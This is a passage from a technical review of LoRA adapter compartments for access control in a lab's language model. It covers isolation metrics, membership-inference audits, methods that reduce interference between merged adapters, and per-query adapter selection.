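The meaning of a gap depends on whether the questions were in the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues do not say which questions they used for the UGI, but a table in their appendix shows that they used training questions for SimpleQA. With Llama, adapters for a single compartment answered 55 per cent of training questions word for word, but only 2 per cent of held-out questions. Even an ordinary adapter trained on all ten subjects reached only 17 per cent on held-out questions. A gap cannot exceed the higher of the two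 accuracies it compares, so held-out questions could not have produced Union's gap of 0.59. The GPQA results suggest the same, with 31 per cent on training questions and 4 per cent on held-out ones.

The table therefore mostly measures how well each mechanism preserves memorised answers. The 2 per cent is not as bad as it looks, because a held-out SimpleQA question is usually about a different fact, and learning who won one prize does not teach a model who won another. But neither kind of question matches what the researcher will ask, which is new questions about facts in the training files. For example, the researcher may ask why the lab changed a filter, when the memo describes the change and its reasons in different words. A lab should write questions like this for each compartment and keep them out of training.

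### Why a small gap is ambiguous

The UGI combines quality with isolation, so a small gap can result from a failure of either. The following invented scores for one compartment's questions show the problem.

| System | Accuracy with permitted adapters | Accuracy with another user's adapters | UGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and accurate | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Isolated, but the merge has forgotten everything | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
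| One model trained on everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Accurate, with a serious leak | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The forgetful merge reveals nothing and the model trained on everything reveals all it has learned, yet both score zero. The leaking system scores much better. Jayaraman and colleagues treat a gap above 0.2 in verbatim accuracy as enough to conclude that access control works. The leaking system meets that standard, but their own Merge results for Llama fail it on SimpleQA, GPQA and RCV1, although no forbidden data went into those adapters. The researchers acknowledge that lost quality shrinks the gap, which is why they use a second measurement.

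Guessable answers also shrink the gap. On WMDP's training questions, single-compartment Llama adapters were right 84 per cent of the time, while Union's gap was only 0.34. If the union adapters were about as accurate, users with the wrong adapters must still have answered about half the questions correctly. This is not necessarily a leak, because multiple-choice answers can be guessed and much of the material is public. To recognise a leak, the auditor has to compare the wrong adapters with the base model alone, which the UGI does not do.

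### Membership inference as an audit

The second measurement, the Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI), uses membership inference. In the standard form that Ran and colleagues describe, an attacker scores a text and concludes that it was in the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is based on loss, the model's average error in predicting each next word fragment, because models usually predict their training text better than new text. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a stronger attack subtracts the base model's loss on the same text. Someone attacking a LoRA adapter can usually do this, because the adapter is useless without its base model.

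The usual measure of an attack's success is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

To compute the DDI, the auditor loads the adapters for one clearance set, then takes members from that set's training data and non-members from the training data of compartments outside the set. The auditor averages the AUC over all pairs of sets. With two compartments on Llama, the attack that subtracts the base model's loss scored at least 0.95 for every mechanism on every data set. Merge on RCV1 had a UGI of only 0.04 but a DDI of 0.95. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that access control remains intact even when quality suffers, and that the DDI is the better audit.

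A high AUC for one pair of compartments may reflect only their different subjects. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that when members and non-members come from different sources, a classifier can often separate them without using the model. Art questions and geography questions differ in this way.

Averaging over both orders of each pair largely solves this, as one of the team's control experiments illustrates. The team trained a single adapter on all compartments and put a tag such as "use domain 1" in each prompt, but the model mostly ignored the tag. On SimpleQA with Llama, one attack then gave an average AUC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so the AUCs for many individual pairs must have been close to 0 or 1. If a model predicts art questions better than geography questions whatever the tag, treating art as the members gives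 a high AUC, and treating geography as the members gives 1 minus that value, so the two average to exactly 0.5. An average well above 0.5 therefore shows that the active adapters change the model's behaviour.

The cancellation works only for the AUC. The team also reports the share of members an attack detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of non-members as members. Guessing would give 0.01, but the same control experiment gave 0.31, which could be mistaken for partial access control in a system that had none.

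A DDI near 1 shows that the permitted adapters are active but doesn't rule out others, so it cannot establish isolation. Suppose the server mistakenly loads the Architecture adapter along with the researcher's two. If the auditor compares Data and Training files with Serving files, the AUC will probably stay close to 1. Only a comparison with Architecture files could expose the mistake, and averaging that result with the others may hide it. Ten single compartments form 90 ordered pairs, so one pair falling from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average by less than 0.006. A lab that uses the DDI should therefore look at the worst pair.

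### The dispute over a high DDI

*PermDoRA* interprets the same measurement in the opposite way. It reports an average DDI of 0.65 for adapters for three SimpleQA subjects on Llama-3.1-8B. Because this is above 0.5, it concludes that "modular composition does not guarantee privacy" and recommends training methods that add formal privacy protection. Jayaraman and colleagues got 0.98 with the same attack, base model and data set, and counted it as a success. If *PermDoRA*'s interpretation is right, their system is the less private of the two.

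The interpretations answer different questions. The Oracle team asks whether the model behaves as it should when a certain clearance is active, so the adapters should have a strong effect on the model. *PermDoRA* asks whether someone who can query an adapter could discover what was in its training data. This would reveal nothing new to the researcher, who may already open every Data file. It would matter in a hospital where staff may query an adapter trained on patient records but may not open the records, or if someone stole the adapter.

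However, the DDI is a poor test of that privacy risk because its non-members come from other compartments. A model might easily distinguish history questions from art questions without revealing which history questions it trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate an attack without non-members drawn from the same distribution as the members. Outsiders rarely have such texts for a commercial model, but a lab can easily produce them by setting aside a random tenth of each compartment's files before training. Ran and colleagues used this kind of split for LoRA adapters and still reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical exam questions, so the privacy risk is real, though the DDI exaggerates it.

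The most important question for the researcher is whether anything from Architecture or Serving reaches the answers. Answering it requires a third comparison, because neither interpretation covers it.

| Question | Adapters loaded | Texts compared | Desired AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the expected adapters active? | Data and Training | Their training files with Architecture and Serving files | Near 1 |
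| Could a user discover which files the Data adapter trained on? | Data | Data training files with held-out Data files | Near 0.5, if users may not open the files |
| Does Architecture material reach the researcher? | Data and Training | Architecture training files with held-out Architecture files | Near 0.5 |

The last test would still miss a leak too weak for the attack to detect. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that the DDI is likewise only as good as the best available attack.

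A more direct test, which needs no attack, is to compare the server with a copy that lacks the restricted adapters. The lab copies the server, deletes the Architecture and Serving adapters and everything computed from them, including cached keys and values, and asks both servers the same questions while logged in as the researcher. With random sampling turned off, the answers should match, apart from occasional rounding differences, which the lab can measure by repeating runs. Song and colleagues found the cache errors through a similar comparison with an isolated server. This test can detect wrong adapters and stale caches, but not secrets in the base model or a shared adapter, because both servers would have them.

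### Measuring retention separately

None of these tests measures how useful a combination is. *PermDoRA*'s merged adapters, for instance, had a DDI of about 0.61 on Llama but answered only about 0.5 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly. The lab also has to compare the combination with each compartment's own adapter and report retention separately for each compartment, because an average of 0.8 could mean 0.8 for both Data and Training, or 1.0 for one and 0.6 for the other.

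Jayaraman and colleagues did not report retention, but their SimpleQA results for Llama allow a rough estimate. A compartment's own adapter had an accuracy of 0.55 on its training questions, and the gap for single compartments was about 0.50, so the wrong adapter probably scored about 0.05. If the wrong combination scored between 0 and 0.05, Merge's gap of 0.18 implies an accuracy between 0.18 and 0.23, or a retention of 33 to 42 per cent. The same calculation gives 36 to 45 per cent for Activate. Union's accuracy must have been at least 0.59, so it retained all of the separate adapters' accuracy and improved on it slightly, perhaps because each union adapter had more data to train on.

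After merging just two compartments, the model could answer fewer than half of these memorised questions that the compartments' own adapters could answer. The UGI, which is meant to audit isolation, fell from about 0.50 to 0.18 even though isolation was never at risk.

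## Why combined adapters interfere and what reduces it

Suppose the researcher asks about the Data files with both adapters loaded. At each layer, the server adds both corrections to the base model's output:

Wx = (W0x + B_D A_D x) + B_T A_T x

The part in brackets is what the Data adapter would produce alone. The last term is a disturbance, the Training adapter's response to a question unrelated to training runs. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) starts from the same split. Researchers disagree about why the disturbance does harm. It may overlap with the Data correction, respond to too many inputs, crowd a few output directions, be too strong, or disrupt later layers. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

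### Updates that overlap

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a common explanation for interference, that two adapters' changes are less effective when added together if they change the same input in similar directions. On this view, a lab should keep its adapters' updates perpendicular.

Pulici and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with this. The updates in their Wikipedia adapters were almost perpendicular, yet merging many of the adapters still lost most of the facts they had learned.

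Two rank-one adapters show how perpendicular updates can still interfere. To measure the overlap of two updates, multiply their matching entries and add up the products. For B1A1 and B2A2, the total equals

(A1 · A2) × (B1 · B2)

where the dot stands for the same operation on two rows or two columns. The overlap is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose both adapters have A = (1, 0), but one changes the first output and the other changes the second. The updates are perpendicular, yet both respond to the input (1, 0), so each disturbs the other's answers. Now suppose the As are perpendicular and the Bs are equal. An input that contains both patterns then pushes the same output twice. A similarity near zero rules out neither problem.

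*PermDoRA* tested whether merging works better when it handles the directions of the updates separately from their magnitudes. Its adapters store each update as a direction of length 1 and a magnitude. One merging rule averages the whole updates. The other, called Riemannian, averages the directions, rescales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by the average magnitude. For pairs of SimpleQA subjects on Llama-3.1-8B, both rules scored 0.532 per cent. For triples, they scored 0.527 and 0.525 per cent, and the differences on Mistral-7B were also tiny. *PermDoRA* concluded that the geometry of the updates does not govern interference.

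These scores are too low to support the conclusion, because two rules that both preserve nothing will tie whatever role geometry plays. With no subject adapter, the Llama model scored between 0.48 and 0.76 per cent in three SimpleQA subjects, so the merged adapters were no better than none.

The single-subject results leave it unclear how much gain a merge could have preserved, because one table gives an average gain of 1.1 percentage points from a subject's own adapter and another gives 11.8. The smaller figure may come from held-out questions, since it implies an accuracy of about 1.8 per cent, close to the 2 per cent that Jayaraman and colleagues measured on such questions. If the merges were also tested on held-out questions, even a perfect merge could have gained only about one point.

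The team also compared the merged models' predicted probabilities with the average of the separate adapters' predictions, which avoids the floor in accuracy. The two rules were again almost equally far from this reference, with divergences of 3.57 and 3.58 for pairs of adapters, so the two rules probably produce nearly the same model. The team attributes this to the updates being nearly collinear, but it measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, which is an angle of more than 80 degrees.

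A simpler explanation is that the experiment mostly compared two strengths of the same merge, so it provides little evidence about overlap. If two updates have the same magnitude, their plain average and their Riemannian merge point in the same direction and differ only in strength. At a similarity of 0.15, the Riemannian merge is 1.3 times as strong. Unequal magnitudes would make the directions differ somewhat.

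### Inputs that trigger the wrong adapter

The Training adapter can disturb a Data question only to the extent that A_T responds to it. If A_T x were zero, B_T would have nothing to expand. Zhang and Zhou therefore choose each adapter's A with the other tasks' inputs in mind, in a method called OSRM:

1. Run the base model on samples from the other tasks (100 per task in the experiments) and record the inputs to each layer as the rows of a matrix H.
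2. Find the r directions in which these inputs vary least.
3. Start A along those directions, start B at zero, and train as usual.

Formally, the second step minimises the size of A Hᵀ while requiring the rows of A to be perpendicular and of length 1. Without that requirement, the minimum would be A = 0, an adapter that learns nothing. The solution consists of the r eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix that have the smallest eigenvalues. Real inputs vary in every direction, so the response becomes small but not zero. Zhang and Zhou let A change during training because freezing it reduced accuracy on the adapter's own task. A changed by at most about 14 per cent.

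OSRM was tested on eight language-understanding tasks. With RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, separate adapters averaged 88.1 and a scaled sum of all eight averaged 70.0. OSRM raised the sum's average to 76.6. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the average from 63.3 to 72.8, compared with about 88 for separate adapters. In both cases OSRM removed roughly a third of the loss, which is good evidence that unwanted responses cause some, but not all, of the interference. The benefit also depended on the merging rule. On the same Llama model, TIES scored 53.0 without OSRM and 52.7 with it.

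The gain from OSRM might be negligible for the researcher. When Zhang and Zhou varied the number of tasks, it made little difference to small merges and began to help only above five.

It also conflicts with isolation. To prepare the Training adapter for every possible combination, the lab would have to set A_T using inputs recorded from the Architecture and Serving files. The Training adapter would then depend on compartments that its users may not access. Zhang and Zhou suggest averaging each task's samples to reduce privacy concerns, but an average of Architecture inputs still contains information from that compartment.

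A variant they describe for existing adapters avoids this by taking a finished update and finding the closest one that uses the less responsive directions. When merging adapters for someone cleared for both Training and Data, the lab could adjust the Training update this way, using inputs from Data alone. The adjusted update may lose some of what the original learned.

### Crowded output directions

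Tang and Yang (*Crowded in B-Space*, 2026) locate most of the interference in B, the matrix that writes an adapter's correction into the output. They found that B matrices for different tasks reuse a small set of shared directions, while the A matrices are much more task-specific.

Suppose each of four adapters pushes an output by 1 along a shared direction and by 1 along a direction of its own. Adding the adapters gives 4 along the shared direction and 1 along each private one, and averaging them gives 1 and 0.25. Either way, the shared part ends up four times as strong as each private part. In compartment adapters, the shared part might be a habit such as answering in the lab's house style, and the private parts would include each compartment's facts.

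Tang and Yang's method, Pico, weakens the over-shared directions in each adapter's B matrix before the merge, then rescales the result. Adding Pico to other merging methods raised their average accuracy by 3.4 to 8.3 points across eight benchmarks in maths, coding, finance and medicine. The merged adapters also outperformed a single adapter trained on all the tasks' data. Pico needs only the adapters, and the lab can apply it to just the permitted ones.

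Crowding may not occur everywhere. *MORE* (2026), a method for combining large pools of adapters for individual subjects, added a similar damping step and saw no significant effect. It found heavily shared directions in only about 25 of 342 layers, so there was little for the step to dampen. The lab can easily check whether its four adapters are crowded, since the calculation needs no training data.

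### The strength of the merged update

A merge can have the right direction but be too strong or too weak. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding them at full strength lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 70.7 to 60.3 per cent, and multiplying the sum by 0.5 raised the score to 70.5. On programming problems, the full-strength sum lowered the score from 62.8 to 44.5 per cent, and halving the sum raised the score to 56.1.

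This shows that an oversized sum can damage abilities the base model already had. It is weaker evidence about what the adapters had learned, because none of the four clearly improved school maths on its own. With a multiplier of zero, which leaves only the base model, the score would have been 70.7.

Some apparent interference comes from faulty adapters. Aharon and colleagues propose checking, before any merge, that each adapter's declared base model matches exactly and that its update is not close to zero. Only 6 of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed. In one merge, a single adapter trained for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 increased the loss on school maths from 9.2 to 21.7 points. A lab that trains its own adapters should rarely make this mistake, but it could if it updates the base model and retrains only some of the adapters.

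*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) sets a separate limit for each layer instead of using one fixed multiplier for all of them. Its adapters teach a model to refuse certain kinds of request, and the server attaches one for each feature that a customer has not paid for. Adding several adapters together made the model refuse permitted requests too. To reduce this, *LOCKET* limits the spectral norm of the sum, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. The limit in each layer is the largest spectral norm of any single adapter there, multiplied by a constant such as 0.8. If the sum exceeds the limit, it is scaled down to fit. Permitted features then lost at most 7 per cent of their quality in the main tests, and at most 15 per cent with eight adapters.

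With a constant of 1, this rule would add adapters that differ but average identical ones, which is useful for compartments. It would leave the two toy adapters from the earlier merging example unchanged, because their sum stretches no input more than either adapter can. Two identical adapters would have a sum twice as strong as either one, so the rule would halve it. The lab would have to compute each limit from the permitted adapters only, whereas *LOCKET* computes it from all of them. There is also no evidence yet that clipping preserves facts, since *LOCKET*'s adapters taught only refusal.

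### Weighting adapters by their inputs

RegMean deals with unwanted responses at the merging step, without changing how the adapters are trained. It solves for one update that reproduces, as closely as possible, what each adapter does on its own inputs. *LoRAccord* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on it for hospitals and other organisations that can share adapters but not data.

The method needs a summary of each compartment's inputs. For an input x, the table xxᵀ contains the product of every pair of its numbers. Averaging these tables over all the word fragments in a sample gives the compartment's Gram matrix G. For K adapters with updates ΔW_1 to ΔW_K, the merged update is

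ΔW = c (ΔW_1 G_1 + ... + ΔW_K G_K) M⁻¹

where M is the average of the Gram matrices and c is a scale. RegMean sets c to 1/K. Before solving, Li and colleagues shrink the entries off each Gram matrix's diagonal by a tenth.

For example, suppose an input direction is independent of the others and its average square is 3 in Data text and 1 in Training text, so that M is 2. With c = 1/2, the Data update gets a weight of 3/4 along this direction and the Training update gets 1/4. If the direction occurred only in Data text, the Data update would keep its full strength. If it were equally common in both, each update would get half, as in a plain average.

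The value 1/K is the best scale for each layer taken separately, but a merged layer receives its input from other merged layers. Li and colleagues therefore choose c by testing the whole model:

1. Build the merge at several scales, for example twelve between 0.025 and 0.5.
2. Run each version on unlabelled inputs from every task.
3. Count how often its answer matches that of the task's own adapter.
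4. Keep the scale with the highest average agreement.

Choosing the scale by agreement doesn't require correct answers. In all seven groups of adapters the team checked, it gave the same scale as using labelled validation data. The best scale was below 1/K for the CLIP image models and above it for the medical models, so no fixed rule would have worked for both.

On CLIP ViT-B/32 with eight adapters, average retention was 63.4 per cent for plain averaging, 71.0 for RegMean and 79.8 for LoRAccord. Of LoRAccord's 8.8-point improvement over RegMean, 5.4 points come from recording the Gram matrices in the base model instead of in each fine-tuned model, and 3.4 come from the choice of scale. On the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, average retention for the same three methods was 74.0, 78.2 and 81.9 per cent.

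Retention overstates how well all these methods work, because the base model can already do part of each task. CLIP ViT-B/32 with no adapter scores about 60 per cent of what the separate adapters score. Above this baseline, plain averaging kept less than a tenth of the improvement from the adapters, RegMean about a quarter and LoRAccord about half.

Combined adapters came closer to the results of the separate adapters on larger models and on text. On Gemma-4-31B, plain averaging of eight medical-image adapters retained 87.4 per cent. The table shows the percentage retained by the two regression methods on these adapters and on language-model adapters.

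| Adapters merged | RegMean | LoRAccord |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for medical images, Gemma-4-31B | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| 6 for logical inference between sentences, Llama-3-8B | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 8 for text generation, Mistral-7B | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| 16 for text generation, Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| 32 for text generation, Mistral-7B | 90.8 | 93.0 |

These figures are much better than any Jayaraman and colleagues achieved by merging factual compartments. But in most of these tasks the model is given the picture or passage it has to work on, and the tasks often differ visibly from one another. The lab's Data and Training files may use much the same vocabulary. If their Gram matrices were identical, the formula would reduce to ordinary averaging with a chosen scale. Choosing the scale might not help the researcher much either, since in the team's tests its benefit grew with the number of adapters.

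The method suits an organisation with many clearance sets. The Gram matrices come from the frozen base model, so they do not depend on any adapter. Each compartment can compute its matrices once, from a few dozen inputs, and the lab can reuse them whenever it merges any subset. The lab only has to choose the scale again for each merge. As with any merge, M and the scale must come from the permitted compartments alone.

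Whoever performs the merge must be trusted with the adapters and the Gram matrices. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee that a Gram matrix hides the text behind it, so the lab should protect each matrix like the compartment it came from. They note that a secure-sum protocol could give the merging server the total of the matrices without revealing any single one. This protection is weak in a lab with overlapping clearance sets, because subtracting the total for {Data, Training} from the total for {Data, Training, Serving} leaves the Serving matrix.

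### Interaction between layers

*PermDoRA* attributes interference to the model's non-linear steps. For example, a unit might switch on only when its input exceeds 1. If the Data and Training adapters each raise the input by 0.6, neither switches the unit on by itself, but together they do. The later layers then receive a signal that neither adapter produced in training. This can happen even if every layer adds the two corrections perfectly.

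The mechanism is plausible, but the team did not measure it; they inferred it because geometry failed to explain the results. LoRAccord provides somewhat better evidence. If layers did not affect one another, the best scale for each layer should be close to the best for the whole model, but often it was not. When Li and colleagues chose the scale by matching the adapters' internal features instead of their answers, they lost up to 8.5 points. Part of this loss may have another cause, since a small error inside the model does not always change the answer.

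One remedy is to merge the layers in order and recompute each layer's inputs from the merged layers below it. Li and colleagues cite several methods that do this, but the lab would need new statistics for every clearance set. Training a union adapter avoids the problem.

### Shared skills and separate facts

Combining adapters worked very well in one group of experiments. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, trained adapters to write text with a requested sentiment or on a requested topic. They then kept several adapters loaded and summed or averaged their outputs. The table shows the percentage of texts from Llama 3.1 8B in which classifiers found the requested property.

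| Requested property | Base model | Best single adapter | Outputs averaged | Outputs summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, three adapters | 58.3 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.4 |
| Topic, two adapters | 45.9 | 67.9 | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| Sentiment and topic together, two adapters | 20.0 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Sentiment and topic together, five adapters | 20.0 | 26.4 | 23.2 | 20.8 |

Lorandi and Belz also tested what they call weight averaging, which did worse on the single properties. It averages the factors separately, which adds cross-terms. The comparison between summing and averaging outputs is cleaner because those two methods differ only in strength.

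Jayaraman and colleagues also averaged outputs, and their factual compartments lost more than half their memorised answers with two adapters and collapsed with more than two. Averaging may have weakened the needed adapter, in which case summing would have prevented this, or facts may be harder to combine than style.

Adapter strength clearly matters, since summing three sentiment adapters kept all of the best adapter's improvement, while averaging them kept about three quarters. But strength cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging did far less damage to sentiment than to facts on the same base model.

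The difference between style and facts does not fully explain the results either. The three sentiment adapters learned the same skill from different collections of reviews, so each pushes the text towards the requested sentiment. Here the shared directions that Tang and Yang want to weaken are the useful ones. When a request needed both a sentiment and a topic, the adapters had different things to contribute, and the benefit of combining them almost disappeared. The summed pair scored 26.8 per cent, against 26.4 for a sentiment adapter alone. On Llama 3 8B, the sentiment adapter alone beat every combination.

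Whether the adapters have learned the same thing seems to matter most. LoRAccord supports this. Li and colleagues divided one task, answering questions about skin images, among ten simulated sites and trained an adapter at each. In a held-out test, the merged adapter scored 96.8 per cent, compared with 88.7 for the best single-site adapter and 98.5 for an adapter trained on all the data.

Merging the Wikipedia adapters preserved most of their shared reading skill but lost most of their separate facts, which supports the same conclusion. A compartment's secrets are like those separate facts, since only one adapter contains each of them.

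Memorisation may make interference worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) links poor merges to overtraining of the individual models. Stopping training earlier suits adapters that teach a skill, but it may not suit an adapter that has to memorise the dates and settings of particular training runs.

Summing adapters at full strength is still worth testing on factual compartments. The lab could load its adapters two, three and four at a time, vary the multiplier between an average and a full sum, and measure how many facts the model recalls from each compartment. If the main problem were that averaging weakened each adapter too much, recall would rise sharply as the multiplier approached the full sum. If recall rose only slightly, or fell, interference from the other adapters would be the more likely cause. The five-adapter result is a reason for caution, because summing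 scored 20.8 per cent, barely above the base model and below the 23.2 per cent for averaging.

### Whether larger models interfere less

A frontier lab's model would be far larger than most of those in these experiments. Zhang and Zhou suggest that larger models merge better because they start with more knowledge, but their own results are mixed. A scaled sum retained 78 per cent of the separate adapters' average score on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 84 per cent on one with 3 billion and 72 per cent on one with 8 billion. With TIES, retention across the same three models fell from 92 to 63 and then 60 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to an earlier generation than the other two, so size was not the only difference.

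In two model families tested by Li and colleagues, larger models retained more after plain averaging. The larger CLIP model retained 74.0 per cent and the smaller one 63.4, but without any adapter they already reached about 71 and 60 per cent on the same scale, so averaging added only about three points to either. The change was more convincing in the Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text. Averaging kept about half of the adapters' improvement at 2 billion parameters and about three quarters at 4 billion.

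The high retention on Gemma-4-31B is also encouraging, although the team did not merge the same adapters on a smaller Gemma model. All of these comparisons used tasks that supply the relevant image or text. Jayaraman and colleagues tested facts stored only in the weights, but their models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show whether a larger model would retain more such facts.

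## Choosing one permitted adapter for each query

A server can avoid interference by never combining adapters at all. When the researcher asks a question, it loads either the Data adapter or the Training adapter, and that adapter works exactly as it did after training. This is selection, and it takes three steps:

1. Look up the user's clearance set and list the permitted adapters.
2. Score each adapter on the list against the query.
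3. Load the adapter with the highest score and answer.

Answer quality now depends on the scoring, because choosing the wrong adapter leaves the model without the facts it needs. Even the best choice fails on a joint question, since neither adapter holds the whole answer.

### Filtering before scoring

Suppose a researcher who isn't cleared for Architecture sends a query that scores 0.8 against Architecture, 0.6 against Data, 0.4 against Training and 0.2 against Serving. A server that shortlists the best two adapters and then removes restricted ones keeps only Data. A server that filters first keeps both Data and Training. On the first server, Architecture changes the answer by taking a place on the shortlist, even though the researcher may not see it.

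Weighted combinations have the same problem. If the server divides each score by the total of all four scores, Data gets a weight of 0.3 and Training 0.2. If it divides by the total of the two permitted scores, they get 0.6 and 0.4. The first method runs both adapters at half the strength of the second, and it weakens them most on subjects that a restricted compartment covers well. A researcher who noticed unusually weak answers on a subject could guess that a restricted compartment covers it.

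If the server scores each adapter independently and loads only the best permitted one, it picks the same adapter whether it filters out restricted adapters before or after scoring. Filtering first is still safer, because scoring time then doesn't depend on how many restricted compartments there are.

### What a wrong choice costs

Fleshman and colleagues introduced AdapterSwap, the earliest system in this section, in 2024. Its selector uses a small separate model to turn the query into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It shortens this list with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups of texts. Each adapter has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that represents its sample texts, and the selector ranks first the adapter whose distribution has the highest density at the query's position.

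The team tested this by giving four models the first half of a document from one of 21 websites and measuring their perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word fragment. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that splits the probability evenly between the correct fragment and one other scores 2. The last column of the table comes from the access-control test, in which the user had access to every adapter except the correct one.

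| Base model | Correct adapter | Top choice (how often correct) | Average of top two | Average of top three | Top choice without access to the correct adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 (81%) | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 (75%) | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 (77%) | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 (69%) | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |

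Loading the top choice performed almost as well as always loading the correct adapter. On Llama-2, wrong choices can explain the whole difference. If 81 per cent of documents had a perplexity of 1.8 and the rest had 15.2, the overall perplexity would be about 2.7, slightly worse than the 2.4 the team measured.

On three of the four models, averaging the top two adapters did worse than using a single wrong adapter, even though the top two included the correct one for 82 to 88 per cent of documents. Halving the correct adapter's strength should not do that much damage. Possible causes include overtraining, since each adapter went through its data ten times, and a scaling error like the one Pulici and colleagues found in their own merge. The paper doesn't establish the cause, so its figures are better evidence for selection than against averaging in general.

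The access-control test shows that the model completes a website's documents much worse without that website's adapter. This doesn't prove isolation, and the test measures recall of training documents, not how well the model answers questions. Selecting the adapter was also easy, because half a page from a hotel-booking site looks very different from half a page of a biology journal. A one-line question about a training run would be harder to place, since it could match either the Data or the Training files.

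Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, ran a harder test on models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one adapter for each of 15 recent papers from machine-learning conferences and asked 450 questions about them. When the team always loaded the correct adapter, the model did better than it did with a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. When a selector chose the adapter by embedding similarity, the model did worse than with the single adapter. Selectors that use the adapters' weights did not consistently close the gap. A lab's compartments are probably more like these papers than like unrelated websites, although the researcher's server has to choose between only two.

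Sometimes none of the permitted adapters fits the query, for example when the researcher asks about Architecture. When Pulici and colleagues ran tests without the correct adapter, they could not distinguish the results of an adapter chosen by embedding from those of a random one. They used only 30 queries, so they could have missed a fairly large advantage from choosing by embedding. Still, a server should probably require a minimum score and use the base model alone when no adapter reaches it.

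### One adapter or a weighted few

AdapterSwap's results suggest loading a single adapter, but *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025), a system for the same purpose, combines several. It keeps an embedding of every training document alongside the adapters. For each query, the server finds the most similar documents that the user may access, loads the adapters trained on them, and adds the adapters' outputs, weighted by similarity. Huawei's *AC-LORA* repository provides code for experiments on RepLiQA, a collection of questions about invented documents, and FlanV2, a large collection of language tasks. The paper reports that the system matched or exceeded the best existing methods of mixing adapters on two data sets.

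This conflicts with AdapterSwap less than it seems to. Lazier and colleagues compared their system with other ways of mixing adapters, and a system can outperform those and still do much worse than the correct adapter alone. The conflict over weighting is more direct. Fleshman and colleagues also tried averaging all permitted adapters with weights from their selector, but left out the results because they were poor.

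The weights in *AC-LoRA* may be too even to explain its better result. According to a third-party summary, the server converts similarities to weights with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to a plain average. Unless the software widens the gaps between scores first, a poorly matched adapter still has a lot of influence. The server also discards adapters that fall below a threshold, according to the summary. If this often leaves just one adapter, the system is mostly choosing a single adapter for each query.

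Back and colleagues help reconcile the two results. When their selector was unreliable, merging its top three choices with TIES scored higher than loading only the top one and matched the single adapter trained on everything. They then removed the selector and merged only adapters for papers that the questions drew on. Quality was highest with one adapter and fell steadily as they added more, up to five. Merging therefore protects against a wrong choice but causes interference on every query.

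Merging several adapters to guard against choosing the wrong one does not always help. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) used Qwen3-8B and merged the adapters for the five documents that best matched each question. The four merging methods it tried scored within about a point of one another, and it concludes that the failure comes from combining independently trained adapters at all.

For the researcher, the evidence supports loading only one adapter when its score is clearly higher than the other's. If the two scores are close, the server could answer once with each adapter and show both answers. This takes about twice the computation but avoids interference between the adapters.

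### Choosing by the adapters' own response

Embeddings represent the query's text but not how the adapters respond to it. *SEQR* instead chooses an adapter by the strength of its response. Networks tend to respond more strongly to inputs that resemble their training data, so at each layer the server picks the adapter whose correction BAx has the largest sum of squared entries.

Computing every correction in full would be slow for a large collection. SEQR gives all the adapters the same random A matrix and trains only B, so A carries no compartment's data. The server computes z = Ax once for all the adapters. Before any queries arrive, the lab has split each B into two factors, B = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying by such a Q does not change a vector's length, so

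‖BAx‖ = ‖QRz‖ = ‖Rz‖

At rank 8, R has 64 entries. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, choosing among 1,000 adapters takes about 64,000 operations, compared with 66 million for computing every adapter's correction.

Freezing A also caused some adapters to give stronger responses than others to any input. An adapter trained on encyclopedia entries had the largest average response on all ten data sets. SEQR corrects for this by recording the mean and standard deviation of each adapter's response to its own training data, then scoring the adapter by how many standard deviations its response to a query lies above that mean. These statistics depend on the compartment's data, so the lab should store them with the adapter and load them only for permitted users.

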